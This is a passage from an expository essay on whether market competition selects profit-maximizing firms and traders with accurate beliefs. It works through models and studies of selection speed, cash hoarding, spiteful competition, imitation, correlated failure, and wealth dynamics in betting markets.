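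Lucas also used the adaptive process to choose among a model's predictions when optimization alone allows more than one. In a simple model economy, the value of money today depends on what people expect it to be worth tomorrow, so many paths of prices are consistent with everyone optimizing and forecasting correctly. If people instead forecast from past prices by a simple rule, and revise their forecasts as they go, the economy tends towards the path on which money keeps its value.

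Lucas and Winter both expect optimizing models to do well in stable, familiar situations, and neither has grounds to expect the same in new ones, so they agree on more than their reputations suggest. They differ on how much of economic life is familiar. Lucas thought economists could concentrate on the steady states, but Winter and Nelson wanted to explain technical change and thought firms were always facing something new.

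### How long selection takes

Even in stable conditions, selection may need more time than an economist can allow it. Suppose that profit maximizers start with 1 per cent of a market and all other firms have 99 per cent. If the maximizers grow at a rate of g a year and the others at h, the number of years until each group has half of the market is

t = ln 99 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows because the other firms together start out 99 times as large as the maximizers, and this ratio shrinks by the same proportion every year. If the maximizers grow by 5 per cent a year and the others by 4 per cent, the maximizers take about 480 years to reach half of the market. After 50 years, they still have only 1.6 per cent. If they grow by 15 per cent a year and the others by 5 per cent, they reach half in about 50 years. In both cases, going from half to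 99 per cent takes as long again.

A larger starting share shortens the process considerably. Maximizers who start with a fifth of the market need about 145 years to reach half of it at the slow rates and 15 at the fast ones. But the difference in growth rates matters more, and for many mistakes it will be small. If growth is proportional to profit, so that lamp workshops charging $10 grow by 5 per cent a year and maximizers charging $12 grow by 5.4 per cent, maximizers who start with 1 per cent of the market need about 1,200 years to reach half.

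Few firms last even a fraction of that time. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015), in *The Mortality of Companies*, examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies and found that about half of the companies of any given age disappear within roughly ten years. Many disappear through mergers, which can end a routine or spread it to a larger company. A small growth advantage therefore has to persist across many generations of firms, which again raises Penrose's question about inheritance.

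This calculation applies to the common case in which every firm makes money and some make a little more. Firms can close much sooner when a mistake is serious enough to cause losses. Selection therefore removes disastrous behaviour quickly but only slowly replaces good behaviour with the best.

Starting positions can also have permanent effects. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison (1994) of competition among organizations with fixed characteristics. The populations took a very long time to settle, and in many cases a weaker strategy was never displaced if it had gained a large enough foothold early. An economist who surveys such an industry at one moment could easily conclude that a strategy is common because it is better, when it only arrived earlier.

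### What data on firms show

If selection were strong and quick, firms in the same industry would be about equally efficient, since the inefficient ones would be gone. Chad Syverson (2011), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reviewed measurements from American manufacturing. The usual measure is total factor productivity, the amount a plant produces from given quantities of labour, machinery and materials. Within narrowly defined industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India the ratio was more than five to one.

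Temporary luck does not fully explain these gaps, since plants that are unusually productive in one year tend to keep most of their advantage in the next. The figures show that competition leaves very unequal firms in business, but they do not directly measure how far each plant is from maximizing profit. Some of the gap may come from better machines or more skilled workers that the statistics fail to record, and an inefficient plant may be doing the best it can with the methods it knows.

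Selection is still visible in the same data, since less productive plants are more likely to close. In some industries it accounts for most productivity growth. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan, 2006) found that almost all of the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from new, more productive shops replacing much less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains. The typical existing shop hardly improved.

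A shop or plant can also survive for reasons other than efficiency. Economists usually measure output in money because few surveys record prices, so a workshop that can charge more for the same lamp looks more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying 11 products for which American census data record physical quantities, including sugar, plywood, concrete and ice. They could then measure how much a plant made with its inputs separately from how much customers would pay for it.

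The most physically efficient plants tended to charge lower prices. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a plant survive, but differences in demand mattered more. A concrete plant with mediocre methods and no nearby competitor may outlast a more efficient one in a town with many competitors. This is selection on profitability, as Friedman's argument requires, but it is much weaker evidence that the surviving plants have found the best way to produce their goods.

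The argument also depends on better firms taking market share from worse ones, so firms' growth is a further test of it. Giulio Bottazzi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate Performances and Market Selection*, followed French and Italian manufacturing firms over several years. The firms differed widely and persistently in productivity and profitability, but these differences explained little about which firms grew. Profitable firms were only slightly more likely than unprofitable ones to expand their sales. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth*, studied firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Productivity accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in growth, and most of this came from changes in a firm's own productivity, not from how productive it was relative to competitors.

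The connection may also have weakened. Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that American businesses' hiring has become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s. More productive businesses still grow faster than less productive ones, but by a smaller margin than before, so g and h in the growth formula have moved closer together.

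Outside money can interfere with selection. Friedman mentioned that a firm that loses resources can continue if somebody adds more, and this happened in Japan. After share and land prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, large banks kept lending to companies that could not repay them, partly to avoid admitting their own losses. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, estimated that about 30 per cent of publicly traded firms were receiving subsidized credit by the early 2000s. Healthy firms in the industries with the most such borrowers invested less and created fewer jobs. The blog post *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) discusses a study by Kiyohiko Nishimura and colleagues (2005), which found that during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997 some relatively efficient Japanese firms closed while less efficient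 ones survived.

### Bids in the Texas electricity market

None of these studies compares a firm's decisions with the best ones available, because researchers seldom know enough to calculate them. Simon had made this objection to Friedman. The Texas electricity market is a rare exception. Power companies there sold most of their electricity through advance contracts, and a smaller amount in an hourly auction that kept supply equal to demand. In the auction, each company submitted a schedule of how much extra power it would supply at each price.

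In *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008), Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used detailed data on these bids and on the cost of running each power plant. From the other companies' bids, they worked out how much power a company would have sold at each price, just as the original lamp workshop knew its sales at every price. They then computed the schedule that would have earned the company the most and compared it with the one it had submitted.

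Reliant, the largest seller, earned 79 per cent of the extra profit it could have made by bidding optimally instead of staying out of the auction. Several small companies earned less than a fifth. They asked such high prices for additional power that they sold very little, even when they could have produced it cheaply, so more expensive plants ran instead. Hortaçsu and Puller found that this raised the cost of generating electricity by more than the large companies' deliberate use of their market power did.

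Good bidding requires skilled staff and software, which cost about the same whether a company sells a little power or a lot. A small company might therefore have maximized profit by not paying for them, but an economist who used the standard model of bidding would still have predicted its bids badly. Competition did not remove such companies either, because the auction was a small part of their business and they could earn enough from their contracts to survive.

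Hortaçsu and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, returned to the same market with a model in which companies differ in how many steps ahead they reason about their rivals. A company at the lowest level ignores what others will do, one at the next level assumes that its rivals are at the lowest level, and so on. Larger companies behaved as if they reasoned further ahead, and their managers' education also made a difference. The model implied that a merger between a small company and a more sophisticated one could lower the total cost of generation despite reducing competition, because the merged company would use a better bidding strategy for the small company's plants. An economist who assumed that every company already bid optimally would miss this gain.

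### Fourth downs in American football

Professional American football teams face a decision that is much easier to study than a company's pricing. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. On the fourth down, a team usually kicks, either to try to score three points or to send the ball far away before the opponent takes over. Instead, it can use the last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards, which is called "going for it". If it fails, the opponent gets the ball where the play ended.

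In *Do Firms Maximize?*, David Romer (2006) used records of more than 700 National Football League games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate the value of having the ball at each point on the field. Romer used only the first quarter of each game, when a team can aim for the largest expected lead without yet worrying about the clock. Because teams rarely went for it on fourth down, Romer estimated their chances of success from similar plays on third down.

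The calculation favoured a kick in 1,604 cases, and teams went for it in only nine of them. In the 1,068 cases where the calculation favoured going for it, teams kicked 959 times. Romer estimated that a team which made better choices would win about one more game every three seasons. That gain is modest, but valuable in a league where owners pay coaches millions of dollars to win.

The case is awkward for the general claim that competition produces maximizers. Coaches face the same decision repeatedly, they have excellent data, and everyone can see who wins. But selection among teams is very weak. Teams share television revenue, so a losing team does not go bankrupt, and the worst teams get the first choice of new players. Owners do dismiss coaches, but a coach who goes for it on fourth down and fails gets more blame than one who kicks and loses gradually. Alchian had noticed that following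 custom protects managers from blame in the same way.

Teams have since moved towards Romer's advice. They went for it on about one in eight fourth downs in the early 2000s and about one in five by the early 2020s. Analysts published similar calculations, teams hired some of these analysts, and a few successful coaches made the bolder choice look respectable to the others, so no club had to go out of business for the change to happen. Predictions made in 2000 with the maximizing model would have been wrong about coaches' choices for well over a decade, but right about the direction they eventually moved.

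Coaches are still more cautious on fourth down than most published models recommend, but those recommendations may be less certain than they appear. Ryan Brill, Ronald Yurko and Abraham Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, Have Some Humility*, repeatedly re-estimated such a model on resampled data to see how often its recommendations changed. They found far more uncertainty about the best decision than popular fourth-down charts suggest, because a few thousand games are too few to estimate precisely the chance of winning from every possible situation. For many close decisions, neither coaches nor economists can say with confidence which choice gives the best chance of winning.

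## Cases where the survivors are not profit maximizers

Football coaches could keep making poor decisions because selection among teams was weak. Economists have also described several markets in which selection is unobstructed but still favours firms that do not maximize profit, or leaves only maximizers but still produces the wrong prices and quantities.

### Paying out too much to survive

A firm needs cash to get through a run of losses, but its owners profit only from the cash they take out. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a model around this conflict. A firm's earnings vary at random around a positive average, its owner decides at every moment how much to withdraw, and the firm goes bankrupt when its cash reaches zero. Profit is the expected value of all withdrawals, with later ones discounted at the rate of interest:

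V = E ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dW(t)

Here r is the interest rate, dW(t) is the amount the owner withdraws at time t, and T is the time at which the firm fails. The formula includes withdrawals rather than earnings. A firm that maximized its earnings, withdrawn or not, would never pay anything out in this model, because withdrawals only bring bankruptcy closer, and its investors would get nothing.

The most profitable policy is to set a ceiling on the firm's cash, withdraw nothing while cash is below it, and withdraw any excess at once. Each additional dollar kept in the firm protects it against bankruptcy, but by less than the one before. At the ceiling, keeping one more dollar in the firm is worth exactly a dollar to the owner, who therefore does better to withdraw anything beyond that.

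This policy makes failure certain. Because the firm's cash never exceeds the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will use it all up, and such a run will eventually occur.

Suppose a workshop earns $10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The best cash ceiling is about $84,000 by Dutta and Radner's formulas. A workshop that starts with this much cash is worth $200,000 to its owner and lasts about 120 years on average. If the owner doubles the ceiling, the workshop is worth about a quarter less but lasts more than 8,000 years on average.

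With any fixed ceiling the workshop must fail in the end, but an owner who lets cash build up without limit may escape. If the owner withdraws a steady amount w each year, which is less than the average earnings m, the chance that the firm never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

where y is the starting cash and s is the variance of a year's earnings. With withdrawals of $8,000 a year, the workshop has a 57 per cent chance of surviving forever. It is worth about $134,000, a third less than under the most profitable policy.

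Investors may still fund such an owner, contrary to a second defence of Friedman's argument, because they insist only on the going rate of return, not on the most that a particular firm could pay. A workshop with an unusually good product can pay the going rate and still keep more cash than a profit maximizer would. Only firms that can barely pay the going rate have to maximize profit. If new firms open every year and a few of them are both productive and cautious, the ones that never fail accumulate. Profit maximizers keep failing, so their number levels off and their share of all firms shrinks towards zero.

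The selection argument assumes that the most profitable firms keep their profits and expand, but in this model they pay those profits out to their owners. Dutta and Radner agree that a rescue could keep a good but unlucky firm going, though if raising money costs more after each crisis, the owners will eventually prefer to close. They also concede that investors would fund only maximizers if entrepreneurs could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Even a short delay in copying brings back the original result. Takeovers may be a more serious difficulty, since a company with a lot of idle cash is an attractive target, and Dutta and Radner leave open how much difference takeovers would make.

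The defender can also point out that a failure that takes 120 years hardly matters when so few companies last that long. But a workshop with more variable earnings fails sooner, after about 48 years on average if the standard deviation is $30,000. An owner who hoards cash can still charge the right price for lamps, so an economist who only wants to predict prices might do well with the maximizing model even if most owners were too cautious. Profit maximizers can also be few but hold most of the wealth, as in a related model by Dutta and Sundaram (1992), mentioned by Dutta and Radner, in which most firms aim to survive.

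### Survival against profit in the laboratory

Dutta and Radner's argument works only if some people care about survival more than a profit maximizer would. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, looked for such people by turning the model into a computer game. Each participant set a ceiling on an account whose balance moved up or down at random five times a second, slightly more often up than down. Any cash above the ceiling went to the participant as a withdrawal. Oprea paid participants only for these withdrawals, which they kept even if the account later went bankrupt. An account that ran out of cash stayed bankrupt until the round ended. Each round ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account vanished.

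In one condition, the most profitable ceiling also gave the account a high chance of survival, and participants moved decisively towards it. In the other, an account with the most profitable ceiling survived only 15 per cent of the time. Participants there kept far too much cash in their accounts, even as they gained experience.

Risk aversion does not explain the hoarding. Cash in the account could vanish at any moment, so hoarding made participants' pay more variable as well as lower. Someone who wanted only certainty would have withdrawn everything at the start and gone bankrupt. More feedback did not reduce hoarding much either. In a version described in Oprea's supplement, one ceiling governed four separate accounts, so participants saw four results per round. The most profitable ceiling was about 11 units of cash, and with that ceiling at least one of the four accounts would survive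 about 80 per cent of the time. After 50 rounds, the typical participant was still choosing a ceiling of 23.

Participants who went bankrupt in the experiment started the next round with fresh cash, so nobody faced selection. The experiment therefore shows the kinds of owners that selection might have to act on, but not which kinds would survive.

### Hurting a rival more than oneself

In Dutta and Radner's model, one firm's decisions about its cash do not affect any other firm. Where there are only a few sellers, each firm affects the others' profits, and Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's argument can then fail. A firm that gives up some profit reduces its own chance of survival, but if its rivals lose even more as a result, it is still more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful".

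Suppose firms A and B make an identical product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| Output of A | Output of B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

When both firms produce 4 units, neither can earn more by changing its own output. Economists call this the Cournot-Nash equilibrium. If A produces 6 instead, its profit falls by 4 and B's falls by 8, so A earns more than B.

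The same holds whatever B does. If A produces a units and B produces b, A's lead over B is

(12 − a − b)(a − b) = (12a − a²) − (12b − b²)

Firm A can influence only the first bracket on the right, which is largest when a is 6. So if selection favours the firm that earns more, it favours an output of 6 against any rival.

Here the firm earns well below its maximum profit, but its rivals fall behind it. The selection argument assumed that they would pull ahead. A defender of that argument can reply that this requires market power. If there are hundreds of sellers, one firm's extra output barely lowers the price, so the firm can't do its rivals much harm. Spite also helps a firm survive only if it has to outlast the same rivals it hurts. Suppose there are many towns with two firms each, and lenders give the most money to the firms that earn the most nationwide. Firms that earn 16 in peaceful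 towns will then grow faster than a spiteful firm that earns 12.

### Copying the most successful firm

This effect can spread through a market without any firm going bankrupt. In the example, B sees that A earned 12 by producing 6, while B earned only 8. If B copies A, total output rises to 12 and the price falls to zero. Both firms stay at 6 if they keep copying whichever output earned the most. If A cuts its output to 3, it earns 9 instead of nothing, but B earns 18 by continuing to produce 6, so A goes back to 6.

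An output of 6 each is the competitive outcome, in which the price equals marginal cost, here zero, and no firm makes a profit. Vega-Redondo (1996) proved a general version of this result. In the model, a fixed number of firms copy whatever output earned the most in the previous period and very occasionally experiment with another. In the long run, they all produce the competitive output. When the price is above marginal cost, the largest producer earns the most, so the others copy its output. When the price is below marginal cost, the smallest producer loses the least, so the others copy that output instead.

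The firms do not maximize profit, since each could earn more by producing less. This may not trouble a defender of the standard model, because prices and quantities are exactly what the model of perfect competition predicts, even with only two firms. An economist would be wrong only to assume that the firms understand their own market power.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that the theory that imitation leads firms to the competitive output fails if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs, such as rent. That firm may still earn the most after it moves away from the competitive output, and the others will then copy it. In theory, the market can drift to any outcome in which all the firms produce the same amount.

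An experiment then tested this with 45 participants in groups of three. Each person chose a quantity between 20 and 40 for 60 rounds, where 20 was best for the group, 30 was the Cournot-Nash equilibrium and 40 was the competitive output. They did not know how their choices determined their earnings, but they saw what the others chose and earned. In some groups, one member received a fixed bonus every round, which had the same effect as lower fixed costs. The bonus made no noticeable difference. Average output was about 34 with or without it, the most common choice was 40, and profits were about 40 per cent below the Cournot-Nash level.

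Sixty rounds were too few to show where such markets end up. Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran a similar experiment for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Participants again became highly competitive in the first 50 rounds, but then they cut output past the Cournot-Nash level, without settling there, and ended up colluding, almost completely in groups of two and largely in groups of three.

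The participants stopped copying the highest earner and began to match the others' output. They also tended to continue a change in output if it had raised their earnings and to reverse it if it had not. They do not seem to have worked out their most profitable response to the others' output. Matching makes expanding unprofitable and cutting back profitable, because the others soon follow. After 50 rounds, an economist would have found good support for the competitive model, but after several hundred more, the model's predicted price would have been far too low.

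### When every survivor maximizes but the market does not settle

Tjalling Koopmans thought that economists who believe in selection should build their theory on the selection process, because selection leads to profit maximization only under some conditions. In their 2002 article, Blume and Easley tested the worry behind this objection. Even if only maximizers survive, their market may not reach the efficient outcome of standard theory, in which nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

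In their first model, firms cannot borrow or attract investors. Each buys inputs with money kept from earlier sales, so profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink. This is close to what Friedman described, and the first part of his conclusion holds. If two firms use the same technology and their owners are equally patient, a firm that maximizes profit drives out one that repeatedly falls short. But an impatient owner spends more of the profits, so a less profitable firm with a more patient owner can outgrow a maximizer.

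The second part of the conclusion can fail. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two firms buy the same input. The first turns each unit into one unit of good X and a little of good Y, and the second makes almost entirely Y. People want the two goods together, like lamps and bulbs. If the first firm has too much money, it makes too much X, the price of X collapses and the firm takes a loss. The second firm then has too much money and makes too much Y, so it takes the next loss.

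If people are fairly willing to substitute one good for the other, these swings die down and the market reaches competitive equilibrium. Otherwise, the swings can continue forever. In one version, the efficient outcome requires the first firm to have about 53 per cent of the two firms' money. If it starts with 60 per cent, its share falls to 40 per cent in the next period and then goes to 81, 33 and 91 per cent. Both firms always make the most profitable use of the money they have, but the market never produces the efficient mix of goods.

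Adding more firms can make the outcome worse. In another example, two firms specialize and two others produce a more even mix of goods. The specialists are more efficient, because together they could produce more of both goods from the same inputs. But when prices swing widely enough, only the two inefficient firms survive, probably because a firm that makes some of each good loses less when one price collapses. An efficient newcomer fails in this market even if it starts with a third of all the money. If the two specialists merged, they could move money between their operations, and the inefficient firms would disappear.

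These examples violate two of the selection argument's premises, because the most profitable way to produce changes as the firms that use it grow, and prices do not settle once only maximizers remain. The examples require goods that people strongly prefer to use together, and firms that cannot lend their money when they expect a bad year. Blume and Easley also prove that if such a market settles with every technology in use, the outcome is the competitive one. Their examples show that selection does not guarantee efficiency, but they do not show how often real industries behave this way.

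### Adding investors

Blume and Easley find that letting investors move money to the firms that are about to do well fully solves this problem if every investor correctly forecasts prices and returns. But those investors never fund badly run firms, so the result comes from their foresight, and selection has nothing left to remove.

If some investors are mistaken, their money can keep inefficient firms in business. Blume and Easley add a third firm to the lamps-and-bulbs economy, which makes only 80 per cent as much as the second from the same inputs. One investor expects the prices that would prevail if everybody forecast correctly. Another always puts 87.5 per cent of their savings into the first firm and the rest into the third.

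At the prices the first investor expects, the two efficient firms are equally good investments, so this investor has no reason to prefer any particular split between them. In the example, the first investor puts slightly too little into the first firm, so good X becomes scarce and its price rises. The mistaken investor has a large stake in the first firm and earns more than enough from it to make up for the waste. Unless the first investor starts with more than 99.9 per cent of the wealth, the mistaken investor never disappears and the third firm stays in business.

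The selection argument rules out this kind of outside money. A defender of the argument can answer that the first investor was not fully rational either, because that investor ignored the other's mistakes. Investors who forecast correctly whatever others do would win in examples like these. Blume and Easley reply that such investors would need to know about everyone else's errors, and that assuming they exist begs the question. Blume and Easley also chose the first investor's rule for dividing money to produce this result, and with other rules the market can recover from any starting point. Whether badly run firms survive then depends on whether markets take wealth away from people with inaccurate beliefs.

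### Failing together

Even correct forecasts can be dangerous if everyone acts on them in the same way. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle 2015) illustrates this with two ferries, one well maintained and one leaking. All rational passengers board the well-maintained ferry, while irrational passengers end up on both. If the well-maintained ferry happens to sink and the leaking one does not, only irrational passengers survive.

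In the model, firms choose between two technologies in every period. The better one works with probability P, greater than one half, and when it fails, only the other one works. Any firm that chose the one that fails goes out of business. Maximizers always choose the better technology, so they all survive t periods with probability Pᵗ and otherwise all fail. A firm that chooses at random is less likely to survive than a maximizer, but some of these firms choose the working technology every time.

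Suppose P is 0.9, and there are 1,000 maximizers and 1,000 firms that each choose the better technology nine times in ten. The maximizers have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods. If the better technology fails exactly once in that time, all the maximizers disappear, while about 39 of the other firms survive.

Kuhle finds the same pattern among investors who lose their business if their return falls below some minimum. Each investor is safest holding a little of every asset, so the rational investors all hold the same portfolio and all fail in a severe crash. Investors who put everything into one randomly chosen asset usually do worse, but a few of them survive the crash because their asset held its value. Someone who studied the survivors would find that none had diversified, and might conclude that diversifying was a mistake.

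The selection argument assumes that over time firms' results depend more on their behaviour than on luck. This is reasonable if each firm's luck is independent, because good and bad luck then roughly cancel out among firms that behave alike. But when all the maximizers make the same choice, they share the same luck, and one bad outcome can eliminate them all.

Kuhle's result depends on an unlimited supply of firms. If the better technology fails five times in 50 periods, the random choosers would need to start with more than 11 million firms to expect a single survivor. Kuhle argues that the result would also hold if successful firms multiplied, which would keep their numbers up. But new maximizers could also enter after a disaster, and then maximizers would not disappear for good.

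A defender can also question the assumption that one firm's choice does not affect what another firm earns. If nearly every workshop used the same technology and it failed, the few that had chosen differently could charge very high prices. A maximizer who expected this might choose the less reliable technology, because it would earn so much on the rare occasions when the other one failed. Profit maximizers could therefore end up spread across both technologies.

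## How markets select traders by the accuracy of their beliefs

In the 1960s, economists extended the selection argument from firms to investors. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 (quoted by Blume and Easley) that if some traders consistently forecast stock prices better than average, "they would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight". Prices would then move closer to true values. The claim that markets shift wealth to the people with the most accurate beliefs is called the market selection hypothesis. Selection works more easily among traders than among firms, because a trader can bet this round's winnings in the next round, while a firm must first turn its profit into growth. In a simple enough market, economists can calculate exactly how much wealth moves and how quickly.

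### How bets move wealth

The simplest market of this kind sells claims on states of the world. A state is one of several possible outcomes, such as heads or tails. A claim on heads pays a dollar if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. In every round, each trader divides all their wealth among the claims. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, set total wealth at 1 and the supply of each claim at one unit, so the price of a claim equals the total amount that traders bet on it:

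p(s) = a₁(s)w₁ + a₂(s)w₂ + …

Here w₁ is one trader's wealth and a₁(s) is the share of it that the trader bets on state s. The price is therefore an average of the traders' bets, weighted by their wealth.

A trader who bets the amount a(s)w on a state can buy a(s)w / p(s) claims on it. If that state occurs, each claim pays 1, and the trader's wealth becomes

w × a(s) / p(s)

Traders gain if they bet a larger share of their wealth on the state that occurs than the market did on average, and lose if they bet a smaller share.

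Suppose the coin is fair and two traders each start with half of the wealth. One bets 50-50, and the other bets 60 per cent on heads and 40 per cent on tails. The price is 55 cents for heads and 45 cents for tails. The 60-40 trader's wealth grows by 9 per cent if the coin lands heads and shrinks by 11 per cent if it lands tails. Since the two outcomes are equally likely, the 60-40 trader tends to fall behind.

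Both traders pay the same prices, so prices drop out of the ratio of their wealth. Each round simply multiplies this ratio by a₁(s) / a₂(s), and taking logarithms turns the product over many rounds into a sum. If state s occurs with probability q(s), the logarithm of w₁ / w₂ changes on average by

I(a₂) − I(a₁), where I(a) = Σ q(s) ln(q(s) / a(s))

The quantity I(a) is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's bets. It is zero if the bets match the true probabilities and positive otherwise.

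The 50-50 trader's relative entropy is zero, and the 60-40 trader's is about 0.02. After 100 rounds, the 60-40 trader typically has 13 per cent as much wealth as the 50-50 trader, or 11 to 12 per cent of the total. By then, the price of heads has fallen from 55 cents to about 51.

After 100 rounds, luck can still hide the difference. The 60-40 trader is ahead if at least 56 tosses land heads, which happens about 14 per cent of the time. After 1,000 rounds the chance of being ahead is below one in a thousand, and the trader's typical share of the wealth is about a billionth. Small errors reduce a trader's share much more slowly, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Someone who bets 51-49 loses about 0.0002 per round, and needs about 10,000 rounds to fall as far behind as the 60-40 trader does in 100.

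### Where prices settle

Blume and Easley (2008) point out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that wealth in this market changes by the same formula as a Bayesian's beliefs. A Bayesian gives a probability to each of several possible models of the world. After every observation, the Bayesian multiplies each model's probability by the chance the model gave to that observation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If we treat each trader as a model and each trader's share of the wealth as its probability, the market price equals the Bayesian's forecast, so prices can become more accurate even if no trader learns anything.

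But selection makes a market only as well informed as its fittest trader, as Blume and Easley (2006) conclude in *The Market Organism*. Suppose the 60-40 trader instead meets someone who bets 30-70 on the same fair coin. If they start with equal wealth, the price of heads starts at 45 cents. The 30-70 trader has the higher relative entropy, about 0.09, so the 60-40 trader eventually wins everything and the price moves to 60 cents, further from the true value of 50 cents than it began.

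If two traders make equally costly mistakes, such as betting 60-40 and 40-60, neither wins. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* shows that the logarithm of their relative wealth then follows a random walk. Each trader repeatedly goes from having almost everything to having almost nothing, and the price keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents.

### Patience and risk

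So far, every trader has reinvested everything and bet according to their beliefs. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if traders all save the same share of their wealth, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the market's wealth. In the coin market, this means betting in proportion to the true probabilities, which gamblers call the Kelly rule.

A perfectly rational trader with accurate beliefs might still depart from the Kelly rule. Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that a correct bet always pays double. A trader who knows this but is less averse to risk than the rule assumes might split their bets 69-31 between heads and tails. Someone who wrongly thinks the chance of heads is 65 per cent and bets 65-35 will grow richer faster if both save the same share of their wealth, because 65-35 is closer to 60-40. Under the 1992 result,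 the market therefore selects for a way of betting, and accurate beliefs alone do not guarantee survival.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that traders with more accurate beliefs do prevail if all traders choose how much to save and are equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a broad class of complete markets, in which traders can bet for or against every possible state. Attitudes to risk do not affect who survives in these markets, as long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

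The reason is that traders disagree more strongly about longer stretches of time. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time is practically certain that thousands of tosses will not come out about half heads, so they will very cheaply sell their consumption in the futures where that happens. A trader who knows the coin is fair buys it, and one of those futures then occurs.

Patience can outweigh accuracy. Economists measure it by the discount factor β, the weight a person gives to satisfaction one period from now relative to satisfaction today. In a complete market with limited resources, any trader whose survival index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their share of the wealth shrinks towards zero. The index is

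ln β − I(a)

In the coin market, a trader with logarithmic preferences saves the share β of their wealth each round. If the 60-40 trader saves 98 per cent and the 50-50 trader saves 95 per cent, their indices are about −0.041 and −0.051. The 60-40 trader has the higher index and eventually holds almost all the wealth, so the price of heads settles at 60 cents even though the 50-50 trader's beliefs are correct.

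Having the highest index does not guarantee survival either. *The Market Organism* shows that if there are at least four states and traders differ in patience, a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish. This happens to traders whose beliefs lie between those of their rivals, because some rival with more extreme beliefs has nearly always been luckier.

### When the market offers no way to bet against a mistake

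Real markets do not sell a claim on every possible state, so traders with accurate beliefs can lose out to traders with inaccurate ones. In an example from *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, two equally patient people invest in the same asset. One knows that it will double their money each period, and the other is sure that it will triple it. The optimist saves more, because both have preferences that make them save more when they expect a higher return. Since both earn the same actual return, the optimist grows richer than the well-informed investor, who by the tenth period has less than 3 per cent of their combined wealth.

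The optimist wins only because the market offers no way to exploit their mistake. Blume and Easley note that in a similar economy with claims on each outcome, the well-informed investor could bet against the optimist, who would then vanish. The example also depends on people's savings responding to expected returns. Someone with logarithmic preferences saves the same share whatever return they expect, and Sandroni found that such traders do well in incomplete markets if their beliefs are correct. But Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, find cases where traders with wrong beliefs survive and continue to affect prices.

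### Noise traders

Noise traders are people who trade on information that has no bearing on what an asset is worth. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) studied investors who misjudge how much returns vary. Some of these investors take too much risk and earn higher returns on average than rational investors. If their trading does not affect prices, they are very likely to end up with a large share of total wealth, even though they spend more.

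Blume and Easley object that the condition about prices rules out the main force working against noise traders. As noise traders grow richer, prices should increasingly reflect their mistakes, giving rational traders a chance to profit at their expense.

Their other objection is that a higher average return does not help a trader survive. Suppose again that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a correct bet pays double. A trader who bets 60-40 gains 4 per cent per round on average, while an overconfident one who bets 90-10 gains 16 per cent. After 20 rounds, the overconfident trader has an average of $19 for every dollar they started with, because they have a small chance of winning a very large amount. But if 12 of the 20 tosses land heads, the expected number, they have less than a cent, while the 60-40 trader has $1.50.

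De Long and colleagues argue that although most noise traders end up with a smaller share of the wealth, a few become so rich that the group's share rises. Blume and Easley show that this argument requires an infinite number of traders. In a market with any finite number of traders, each with their own coin, every overconfident trader eventually loses out, and so does the group. The two sides disagree partly about timescale. With a million overconfident traders, enough would be lucky to keep the group's average wealth close to its high expected value for a few dozen rounds.

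### Growth, preferences and time

Preferences matter again if the economy keeps growing, because people then expect to be richer later, which makes some of them much less willing to save than others. Blume and Easley show that this adds a term to the survival index, which depends on the growth rate and on how the person values additional consumption. The same effect would occur in an economy without uncertainty, so they think attributing it to risk aversion is misleading.

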